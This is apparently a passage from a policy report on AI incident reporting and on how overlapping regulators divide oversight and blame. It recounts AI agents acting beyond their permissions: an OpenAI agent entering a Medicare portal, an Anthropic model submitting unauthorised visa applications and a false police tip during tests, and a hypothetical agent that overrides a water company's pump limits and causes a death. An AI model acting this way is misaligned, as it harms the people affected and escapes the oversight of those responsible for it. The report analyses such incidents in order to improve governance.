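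The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and Albanese called the incident minor in terms of personal privacy. But the portal still had its flaw nearly three months after the agent got in, and an attacker might have found it. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that attackers now exploit a new flaw within about ten hours of its detection, down from about two and a half years. OpenAI's email sat unread for more than 30 hours, though Burke's figures are rough and may not apply to an obscure statistics portal.

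### What Australia's inquiries recommended

The prime minister's department carried out a rapid review with several other bodies, and on 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), one was to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour as well as agents' cyber incidents. Another was to encourage companies to report near misses by protecting those that do. The government also plans a new AI safety regulator, and will consider a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

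Australia already has a model for such protection. Since 2024, its law has limited how agencies can use what a company tells the cyber authorities about an attack, so regulators generally can't use it against the company. This makes early reporting safer for companies, but it is harder to justify for an AI developer, which may have caused the incident it reports. A reasonable compromise would protect what a company reports within the deadline, while leaving investigators free to find the same facts in other ways.

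The government did not publish the review's findings, so outsiders cannot tell why passing on the news took nine days. The public learned more from the documents the senator had requested. Services Australia helped carry out the review, even though the review covered its own handling of the email. An authority from outside the response should have led that part.

Parliament's joint committee on AI held its own inquiry. At its hearing, OpenAI admitted that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). In an October letter to the prime minister, the committee's Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair recommended independent audits of leading developers and clear deadlines for reporting incidents. They also wanted companies that train models in Australia to give the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence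 agency, early access to new ones, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which cites ABC News.

Audits could address the 55 days, because auditors could check whether a developer reviews its agents' logs. Reporting deadlines address the 29 days. Neither would ensure that a warning moves quickly once it reaches the government, but a deadline for agencies to pass reports on would be easy to add.

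### One incident, five authorities

Suppose a water company in Portugal uses an AI agent as a safety system for its pumps. A large Californian developer built the agent on its own general-purpose model, which it also sells in New York. One night in January 2028, the agent overrides the limits the water company set and burns out the pumps. A patient who depends on home dialysis dies, and the agent is still connected to a second pumping station.

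| Who must report, and to whom | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Does it apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, to Portugal's market surveillance authority (AI Act, Article 73) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a death | 2 days for the disruption; 10 days for the death | Not in practice, until the high-risk rules apply on 2 December 2027 |
| Water company, to the developer and then the Portuguese authority (AI Act, Article 26) | A serious incident with a high-risk system | Immediately | No, from 2 December 2027 |
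| Developer, to the European Commission's AI Office (AI Act, Article 55) | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | Yes |
| Developer, to the AI Office (code of practice) | The same disruption and death | 2 days and 10 days | Yes, for developers that have signed the code |
| Developer, to California's Office of Emergency Services (SB 53) | Loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days | Yes |
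| Developer, to a suitable public authority, such as the police (SB 53) | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Yes |
| Developer, to the oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services (RAISE Act) | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | No, from 1 January 2027 |

The developer thus has to inform five authorities, and the deadlines start running at different times. Under Article 73, the two days can start when the water company learns of the disruption, while the code's two days start when the developer learns that its model was involved. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident occurred. If the water company spends a week suspecting a broken valve, the developer might miss the deadline in Portugal before it even hears of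 the disruption.

The code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, also requires an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that. A serious cybersecurity breach involving the model has its own deadline of five days. Under EU cybersecurity law, the water company must also send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72.

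California's 24-hour rule has the shortest deadline of the developer's duties but is the least specific. SB 53 doesn't name an authority to notify, so the developer has to choose a suitable one. For an incident at a pumping station in Portugal, a police department in San Francisco is unlikely to be suitable. The developer could call the Portuguese emergency services, but it would help to find their number before an incident happens.

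Now suppose the agent overrides its limits in the same way, but an engineer stops it before the pumps burn out, so nobody dies and the water keeps flowing. The fault in the agent is the same, but Article 73 no longer applies, and neither do the loss-of-control rules in California and New York unless another part of their definitions fits. In the Medicare incident, too, something clearly went wrong without causing the kind of harm that most of these laws require, which is why the Australian recommendation on near misses matters.

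Lower thresholds would produce more reports, including many trivial ones. A sensible rule would require a short notice of any incident in which an agent enters an outside system without permission or overrides a safety limit, and a full report only if there was serious harm.

### A single place to report

If the developer could report to a single office, it could send one report by the shortest deadline and leave officials to work out who needs it. Staff there could also see that a Portuguese water company, a bank in New York and a hospital in California had reported the same fault. In the example of the model that drops the word "not", an office that received all the reports was far more likely to notice a problem than any one regulator.

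The European Commission proposed something similar in November 2025, a common entry point for incident reports under cybersecurity and data protection law. California and New York could agree on a common form without new federal legislation, although Congress may override their reporting rules before they do.

The main risk of a single reporting point is delay. In the Medicare case, OpenAI sent its warning to one inbox, which nobody checked for a day and a half. If the reporting point has no staff at night, or waits to verify each report before forwarding it, every authority hears late. It would also hold records of unrepaired flaws, which would be valuable to attackers. And a country's law may not let officials send some of the information in a report to another country.

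Under PPD-41, by contrast, a victim can contact any of several agencies, and the first to hear tells the others. This has no single point of failure, but each agency has to recognise what it has received, which took Services Australia several days.

A shared form that sends copies to all the relevant authorities at once would combine most of the advantages. The developer would fill in one report, each authority would keep its own powers, and nobody would have to decide first who leads. Sensitive technical details could go only to the authorities that need them. Reporting thresholds and deadlines would still differ, but the form could calculate each deadline and show the developer which comes first.

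### The Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration has moved toward a central system since 4 October 2026, when the president announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its other leaders are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Townhall reports that the group will review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and recommend how the government could respond better, including with its existing powers.

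The group adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then to deliver its report, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. Michael is to build the reporting system for developers.

In the first case, which came before the charter, Anthropic found in late September that one of its models had used government systems without permission during tests. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the model submitted one visa application to the State Department in May and 19 more in August. None went through, and the model did not hack the department's systems. Another incident involved a false tip to the Philadelphia police about a homicide.

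Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October and the task force the next day, up to five months after the first application. One developer's tests had affected a federal department and a city police force, which would not normally have shared information with each other. A central office that received both reports could connect them.

On 9 October the task force's leaders responded that notification "is not optional" and that developers must report incidents immediately, but they named no deadline or penalty. Eight days later Clayton still described mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The charter reportedly also raises the question of whether the law should require developers to notify the government (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*), which suggests that it does not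 yet do so. Developers will probably comply anyway, because they want good relations with a government that buys their products and can restrict their exports, but this kind of pressure is hard to apply evenly.

Representative Lori Trahan criticised the task force for having no lasting strategy backed by Congress. That could matter for incident reporting, because a new administration may drop a system that its predecessor's task force built. A statute could also settle what counts as an incident, which the October statement left open.

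The choice of leaders may discourage developers from being candid. Ferguson helps lead the task force that wants early reports, and his agency, the FTC, is investigating AI companies over similar incidents. Michael's department buys models and has fought Anthropic over the limits on their use. A developer's lawyer would reasonably ask who will see a report and what they may do with it. The task force could answer with a written rule similar to Australia's limits on the use of reports.

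### Keeping investigations from colliding

After a serious incident, several prosecutors may want the same logs and witnesses. If one US attorney's office is investigating a developer for computer intrusion and another wants the developer's engineers to testify against a foreign hacker, the second office may offer the engineers immunity that ruins the first office's case.

The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October to prevent clashes of this kind, and announced it on 5 November. Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss lead it and report to Attorney General Todd Blanche, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its members include the FBI and the National Security Division.

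Its tasks, according to the National Law Review, are to organise the department's civil and criminal AI cases, prevent conflicts between investigations and act as the main contact for Clayton's group. At its request, other parts of the department should tell it before they open an AI case, bring charges or agree a settlement. They apparently do not need its approval, but the National Law Review expects the extra step to slow investigations, and points out that it gives a company's lawyers another office to lobby.

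That delay may be worthwhile in a complicated case, where a clash could waste months. In a fast incident, the FBI should be able to act first and notify the task force afterwards. PPD-41 gives the FBI the lead on investigating significant cyber incidents, and the published tasks don't clearly take it away. The two arrangements are compatible if the task force decides between legal cases and the FBI runs the urgent inquiry.

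The task force has authority only within the Justice Department, so it cannot stop an FTC inquiry, a Senate hearing or a state attorney general's suit from interfering with a prosecution. It has also absorbed the team that the department formed in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws. California's emergency office may hold the earliest report of an incident, and its staff might be slower to share that report with a department that wants to overturn the law it was filed under.

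### A channel between Washington and Beijing

An agent from an American developer could also break into a network in China. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers and might reasonably take it for an attack by the NSA. American officials could make the same mistake about an agent from a Chinese developer.

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, with a further exchange due by November. The channel lets either government tell the other that an intrusion was an accident, identify the agent's traffic and explain how to block it, but it does not make either one a lead authority for the other.

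Earlier channels between the United States and China give some reason for caution. The two countries agreed on a hotline for cyber matters in 2015, but relations worsened and officials made little use of the wider dialogue. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel is least likely to work when both sides are angry, which is also when a mistake would be most dangerous. Technical staff who exchange test messages every week could probably keep a channel open more easily than ministers who need political approval to take a call.

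Another difficulty is that the other side may not believe the warning, since a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to blame a runaway agent. To be convincing, a warning should arrive before the other side complains and include details that investigators can check, such as the times of the agent's connections. But these details may reveal how the developer's systems work, or expose a flaw in the victim's network that intelligence agencies want to keep secret for their own use.

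The US government also can't warn China about an incident it hasn't heard of. OpenAI took 84 days to report an intrusion to Australia's government. If an American developer took that long to report one to the US government, Chinese investigators might find the agent and draw their own conclusions long before the US sent a warning through the channel.

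## Who answers for failure when authorities overlap or leave gaps

After an incident, the public wants to know which officials should have prevented it. If several authorities shared oversight, each may have made a mistake that would have been harmless by itself. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands, where so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result.

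In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson prefers to ask whether something a particular official did or failed to do helped cause the harm, and whether that official acted under compulsion or in ignorance. Blaming the person at the top seldom helps because, as he points out, a leader who accepts full responsibility usually suffers little for it, and the search for others at fault often stops there. Blaming the whole organisation makes everyone in it equally guilty or equally innocent.

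Who answers for a failure depends on how one describes it. No one person caused the leak of nearly five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, but particular supervisors ignored warnings that safety equipment might fail. In the invented hospital case, no official caused the whole incident, but somebody may have decided not to test whether the agent would use passwords it found. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, also think other philosophers have been too quick to conclude that joint action can leave individuals without responsibility.

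Official inquiries often avoid naming individuals. The 9/11 Commission, for instance, wrote that "information was not shared", and one of its co-chairs later said that naming culprits would have split the commission. Thompson understands the political reasons but objects that unless readers know who failed to share the information, they can't tell which jobs to redesign.

### Blame under each division

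Under division by region, the freight company can immediately name its own country's authority, and that country's parliament can question the authority's head. But only the authority in the developer's country had a chance to test the model, and it answers to a parliament elected by that country's voters. It is also hard to sue from abroad. Under the GDPR, for example, people can sue a data protection authority that leaves their complaint unanswered for three months, but only in the authority's own country.

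If each authority covers a sector, most people can guess that the medical regulator answers for hospitals. But when a flaw in a general-purpose model harms a clinic, a bank and a driver, all three regulators can truthfully say that the model was not their responsibility. If each authority performs one function, such as testing or enforcement, the testers can say that they reported the danger, the enforcers can say that the report was too vague to use, and both may be right.

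Dividing oversight by threat makes the responsible authority easiest to identify but its work hardest to check. If the NSA misjudged a model's ability to hack, members of the congressional intelligence committees could question the agency's director, mostly in closed hearings. If someone sued, the government could ask the court to keep the evidence secret, which can end the lawsuit.

Suing a regulator for damages rarely works, however responsibility is divided. American law bars most claims over decisions it leaves to officials' judgement. In 1988, however, the Supreme Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine because they claimed an agency had licensed it without the test data the rules required. In Britain, the liquidators of the collapsed bank BCCI had to prove that the Bank of England acted in bad faith, and they gave up in 2005 after 12 years. Victims therefore have a better chance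 if the law gives an authority a specific duty, such as running a certain test, than if it makes the authority broadly responsible for safety.

### The case for a second reviewer

Overlapping authorities can also prevent failures. The political scientist Martin Landau made this argument in "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap" (1969). He described a flight that landed safely with a damaged rudder because the pilot could compensate with other parts of the aircraft. Landau thought governments should value redundancy too. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), he relied on the mathematician John von Neumann's result that the chance of failure falls exponentially as a system gains redundant parts.

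He also argued that an organisation with the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors, according to Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). A government with only one AI tester, for example, has no second result to check the first against. Landau and Chisholm went further in *The Arrogance of Optimism*, calling efficiency the "most pernicious doctrine" ever imposed on public administration.

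Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer misses 20 per cent of dangerous AI systems and wrongly objects to 5 per cent of harmless ones. If two such reviewers work independently and either can block a system, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of dangerous systems. A third reviewer would reduce this to 0.8 per cent. But two reviewers would also wrongly block more harmless systems, 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75 per cent of them.

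| Arrangement | Dangerous systems missed | Harmless systems blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 5% |
| Two independent reviewers, either can block | 4% | 9.75% |
| The same, but each relaxes and misses 35% | About 12% | 9.75% |
| The same, but their errors always coincide | 20% | 5% |
| Two independent reviewers, both must object | 36% | 0.25% |

The value of the second reviewer depends on how common dangerous systems are. If 10 systems in 1,000 are dangerous, one reviewer lets 2 of them through and wrongly blocks about 50 harmless ones. Two reviewers who can each block a system let through 0.4 on average and wrongly block about 97. They therefore block about 29 more harmless systems for each additional dangerous one they catch. That is worth doing to prevent an epidemic but not to prevent bad advice about train times.

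Dividing oversight by kind of work can easily produce the arrangement in the last row. If a testing institute has to find a danger and a separate regulator has to agree before anyone stops the system, a mistake by either leaves the system running. The British proposal to have AISI supply the evidence and a new regulator enforce the limits would carry this risk. The regulator could reduce it by acting on its own evidence, such as independent checks it could demand from developers.

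### Reviewers who rely on each other

Landau's calculation treats authorities as machine parts that fail at a fixed rate, but officials can decide how hard to work. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models agencies that choose their own effort and may disagree with the politician who assigns the task. If each agency relies on the others to do the work, several agencies can be less effective than one.

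In the illustration, moderate relaxation removes half of the gain. Two reviewers become worse than one careful reviewer only if each misses more than about 45 per cent (the square root of 0.2). Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review* describes a similar problem in legislation. Everyone with a veto sometimes counts on the others to read a bill closely, so a bill occasionally passes without anyone having done so.

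Ting finds that assigning a task to several agencies can help when the politician and the agencies want different things, but is less useful if even one agency largely shares the politician's aims. It may also be unnecessary if the politician can take the task away from an agency. A minister who trusts AISI's judgement would therefore gain less from a second institute than a minister who suspects AISI is too lenient.

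Shared errors are a more serious problem, because extra effort may not remove them. The space shuttle Challenger had a second rubber seal in each booster joint in case the first leaked, but on a cold morning in 1986 both seals failed in the same joint. Two AI testers who use the same benchmark, or depend on records from the same developer, tend to miss the same faults. If half of each reviewer's misses in the illustration come from a shared blind spot, together they miss about 11 per cent of dangerous systems instead of 4 per cent.

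After the attacks of 2001, American officials sent more guards to nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan identified three ways in which more guards could make a site less secure: one error could affect all the guards, guards could leave the work to each other, and managers could take more risks because they felt safer. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system in *How a System Backfires*, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about shared errors.

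Outsiders also find it hard to judge whether two safeguards are independent. Downer (2009), in *When failure is an option*, argues that regulators, including those in aviation, use the idea of redundancy in ways that lead to imperfect predictions. AI authorities could check for independence by giving two testers the same models with planted faults. If both keep missing the same faults, a third tester would add more by using different methods.

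Overlap can also raise companies' costs. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues studied partnerships between Chinese authorities and private contractors and found that contractors' compliance costs rose with bureaucratic redundancy, though not linearly. But Foarta (2022), in *How Organizational Capacity Can Improve Electoral Accountability*, argues that assigning the same policy to several agencies of different capacity may help voters hold politicians to account.

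### When many could act and nobody does

Ting's agencies have a task that they may neglect, but often several authorities could deal with a problem and none has to. The law professor William Buzbee called this a regulatory commons in 2003, by analogy with a shared pasture that herders overgraze. In his version, the authorities share an opportunity to regulate and neglect it.

Buzbee traces regulators' neglect to their incentives. People who want action don't know which regulator to approach, so they spread their complaints and each regulator sees little demand. Each regulator also risks having others undo its work if it acts, and is unlikely to be blamed if it does nothing. Buzbee expects neglect especially where regulators' jurisdictions do not match the causes and effects of the harm. This mismatch is usual with general-purpose models.

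Suppose an inquiry into a faulty model would cost an authority 10 units in money and trouble and earn 30 in public credit. A sole authority would gain 20 by acting. If five authorities could claim a share of the credit, each would expect only 6 and so lose 4 by acting. None begins, even though the inquiry is worth three times its cost. The gap is hard to see on a chart of responsibilities because five authorities appear to cover the problem.

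Buzbee argues that such neglect can alternate with strict regulation after a crisis. Australia's plans for mandatory reporting, which followed an OpenAI agent's entry into a Medicare portal, fit this pattern. But crises don't reliably correct the underlying problem, because once attention fades, the same authorities again have little to gain from acting alone.

### Capture, and the choice of regulator

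Another argument for several authorities is that a company finds it harder to win them all over. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort developed this argument in "Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior" (1999). In their model, a regulator learns things that a company wants to hide, and the government has to make honesty more attractive than whatever the company would offer for silence. If two regulators each know only part, and neither knows what the other has found, the company gains less by winning over either one than it would by winning over a single regulator who knew everything. The government can therefore pay less to keep both honest.

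For AI, one authority might see the results of pre-release tests while another receives incident reports. A developer that persuaded the testers to overlook a fault could still expect the incident reports to reveal it.

This protection disappears if the company can choose its regulator. In March 2007 the American mortgage lender Countrywide moved its bank to a different federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Several of those firms failed in the following two years, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the office. Thompson describes a similar conflict at the credit rating agencies, which knew that a bank could take its business elsewhere if they rated its securities harshly.

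If a company has a 30 per cent chance of winning over any given regulator, it has a 9 per cent chance of winning over both of two independent regulators and a 51 per cent chance of winning over at least one of them. Separate regulators therefore make capture harder when the company must satisfy all of them, and easier when it needs only one.

### Ninety-four requirements and ten groups

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, distinguishes fragmentation, overlap and duplication in its 2015 guide to judging such arrangements. Work is fragmented if more than one agency is involved in the same broad area. Agencies overlap if they have similar goals, do similar things or serve similar people. They duplicate each other if they do the same thing for the same people. For example, the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre overlap if both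 test models for hacking ability, and duplicate each other if they run the same test on the same model for the same users.

GAO's auditors look for both good and bad effects before recommending a change. This fits Landau's argument, because repeating a test wastes money if nobody doubted the original result but is valuable if it catches a mistake.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 94 current AI requirements in federal laws, executive orders and guidance that applied to or affected the whole government, and listed ten oversight and advisory groups in the executive branch. Most of the requirements concern how agencies buy and use AI, so the count is weak evidence about the oversight of developers. GAO did not say how many of the 94 overlap. The list dates from July 2025, and directives issued in 2026 added more requirements.

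An outsider reading the descriptions of the ten groups would find it hard to know whom to ask. The National AI Advisory Committee advises the president, but the Commerce Department oversees it. A select committee on AI and a subcommittee on machine learning and AI belong to the same White House council, and one acts as the operations arm of the other. Several other groups coordinate research across agencies.

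An auditor can name the agency that failed to act but can't make it act. In 2023 GAO made 35 recommendations on AI to 19 agencies, and by its count they had implemented only four by July 2025. The White House budget office and science office declined to meet GAO's auditors for the later review, although the science office sent written comments.

### Many committees, little scrutiny

Congress also divides its oversight. The 9/11 Commission found in 2004 that leaders of the Department of Homeland Security had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees, and it recommended one principal committee in each chamber. Each chamber named one, but older committees kept most of the responsibility for subjects such as immigration and the Coast Guard. By about 2010, the department counted more than 100 committees and subcommittees overseeing it.

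More committees don't necessarily produce closer scrutiny. In *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, Gailmard models several legislative bodies that can each spend resources to inspect an agency. Because each learns what the others find, each may wait for another to inspect, and together they inspect less than would benefit them all. An agency could spend much of its time preparing testimony without anyone examining its work in depth.

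The June 2026 US order on AI could create the same difficulty. Its testing framework involves the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and NIST, and at least four committees in each chamber of Congress oversee one of them. If a dangerous model passed the tests, each committee could question its own agency, and that agency could blame another. In Britain, two parliamentary committees proposed different new AI regulators in the autumn of 2026.

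### What each remedy fixes

| Remedy | What it mainly fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Named lead authority | Doubt about who acts and whom to blame | Others may relax; the lead may dismiss a correct objection |
| Written agreement between agencies | Confusion over routine handovers | Staff time; agencies may ignore it in a crisis |
| Duty to explain inaction | Gaps in which everyone waits | Time taken from cases; standard replies |
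| One legislative committee | Conflicting demands and shallow questioning | Loss of a second opinion; members may grow close to the agency |
| Joint audit | Failures at the seams between authorities | Delay; auditors have to share secrets |

A named lead needs time and money to do the job. The Biden administration told federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers for their own use of AI, and GAO's 2025 list still includes this requirement. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) found that, as of October 2024, 80 of 266 agencies had publicly named a chief AI officer, and 89 per cent of these officers already had another major job. Nearly two thirds of agencies had made no specific request for AI funding.

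A lead authority can also remove the benefit of overlap if it can overrule a second reviewer's warning of danger. The law could let the lead order action on behalf of all the authorities but require it to publish its reasons before rejecting another authority's warning. If the reasons must stay secret, the lead could give them to a legislative committee instead.

From 1997, Britain's Treasury, Bank of England and Financial Services Authority had a written agreement setting out each body's role in a financial crisis, but nobody was clearly in charge when Northern Rock got into trouble ten years later. Thompson suggests regular joint meetings and a rule on which body has priority when they conflict. The priority rule would have helped most with Northern Rock.

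A duty to explain inaction most directly addresses Buzbee's problem, because an authority can no longer avoid blame by staying silent. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency had to give reasons based in the law for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. In December 2009, under a new president, the agency formally found that the gases endangered the public. American courts are much less willing to review a decision not to enforce a rule against a particular company. The EU rule helps here by requiring the AI Office either to act on a national authority's request to investigate or to explain why it won't, but it does not help a victim who has no authority on their side.

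Merging committees would give voters a single committee to hold responsible, but members whose committees would lose work have reason to oppose it, as the Homeland Security case suggests. A legislature could instead hold joint hearings with every authority after a serious incident, which would make it harder for an agency to blame one that wasn't there.

When several agencies share responsibility, their auditors can investigate a failure together. After the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, the inspectors general for the intelligence community, the CIA, the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security jointly reviewed how the agencies had handled information about the bombers, and published a summary a year later. An AI incident that crosses borders would be harder to audit this way, because the audit offices would need each country's permission to share evidence.

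If private auditors do the work, someone also has to stop developers from choosing a lenient one. Thompson describes a proposal for credit ratings that the US Senate adopted in 2010 but that was left out of the final law. An independent board would have chosen the agency that rated each new security, based on the agency's past performance, and the bank would still have paid for the rating. A similar board could assign auditors to AI developers.

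Thompson proposes making particular people responsible for how authorities divide the work. They would look for faults in the division, recommend changes and take the blame if they missed an obvious fault. He acknowledges that this adds more people, who must themselves be overseen, but thinks it worthwhile if they have no other task and no interest in the outcome. For AI, they could begin with incidents that two authorities each thought were the other's responsibility.
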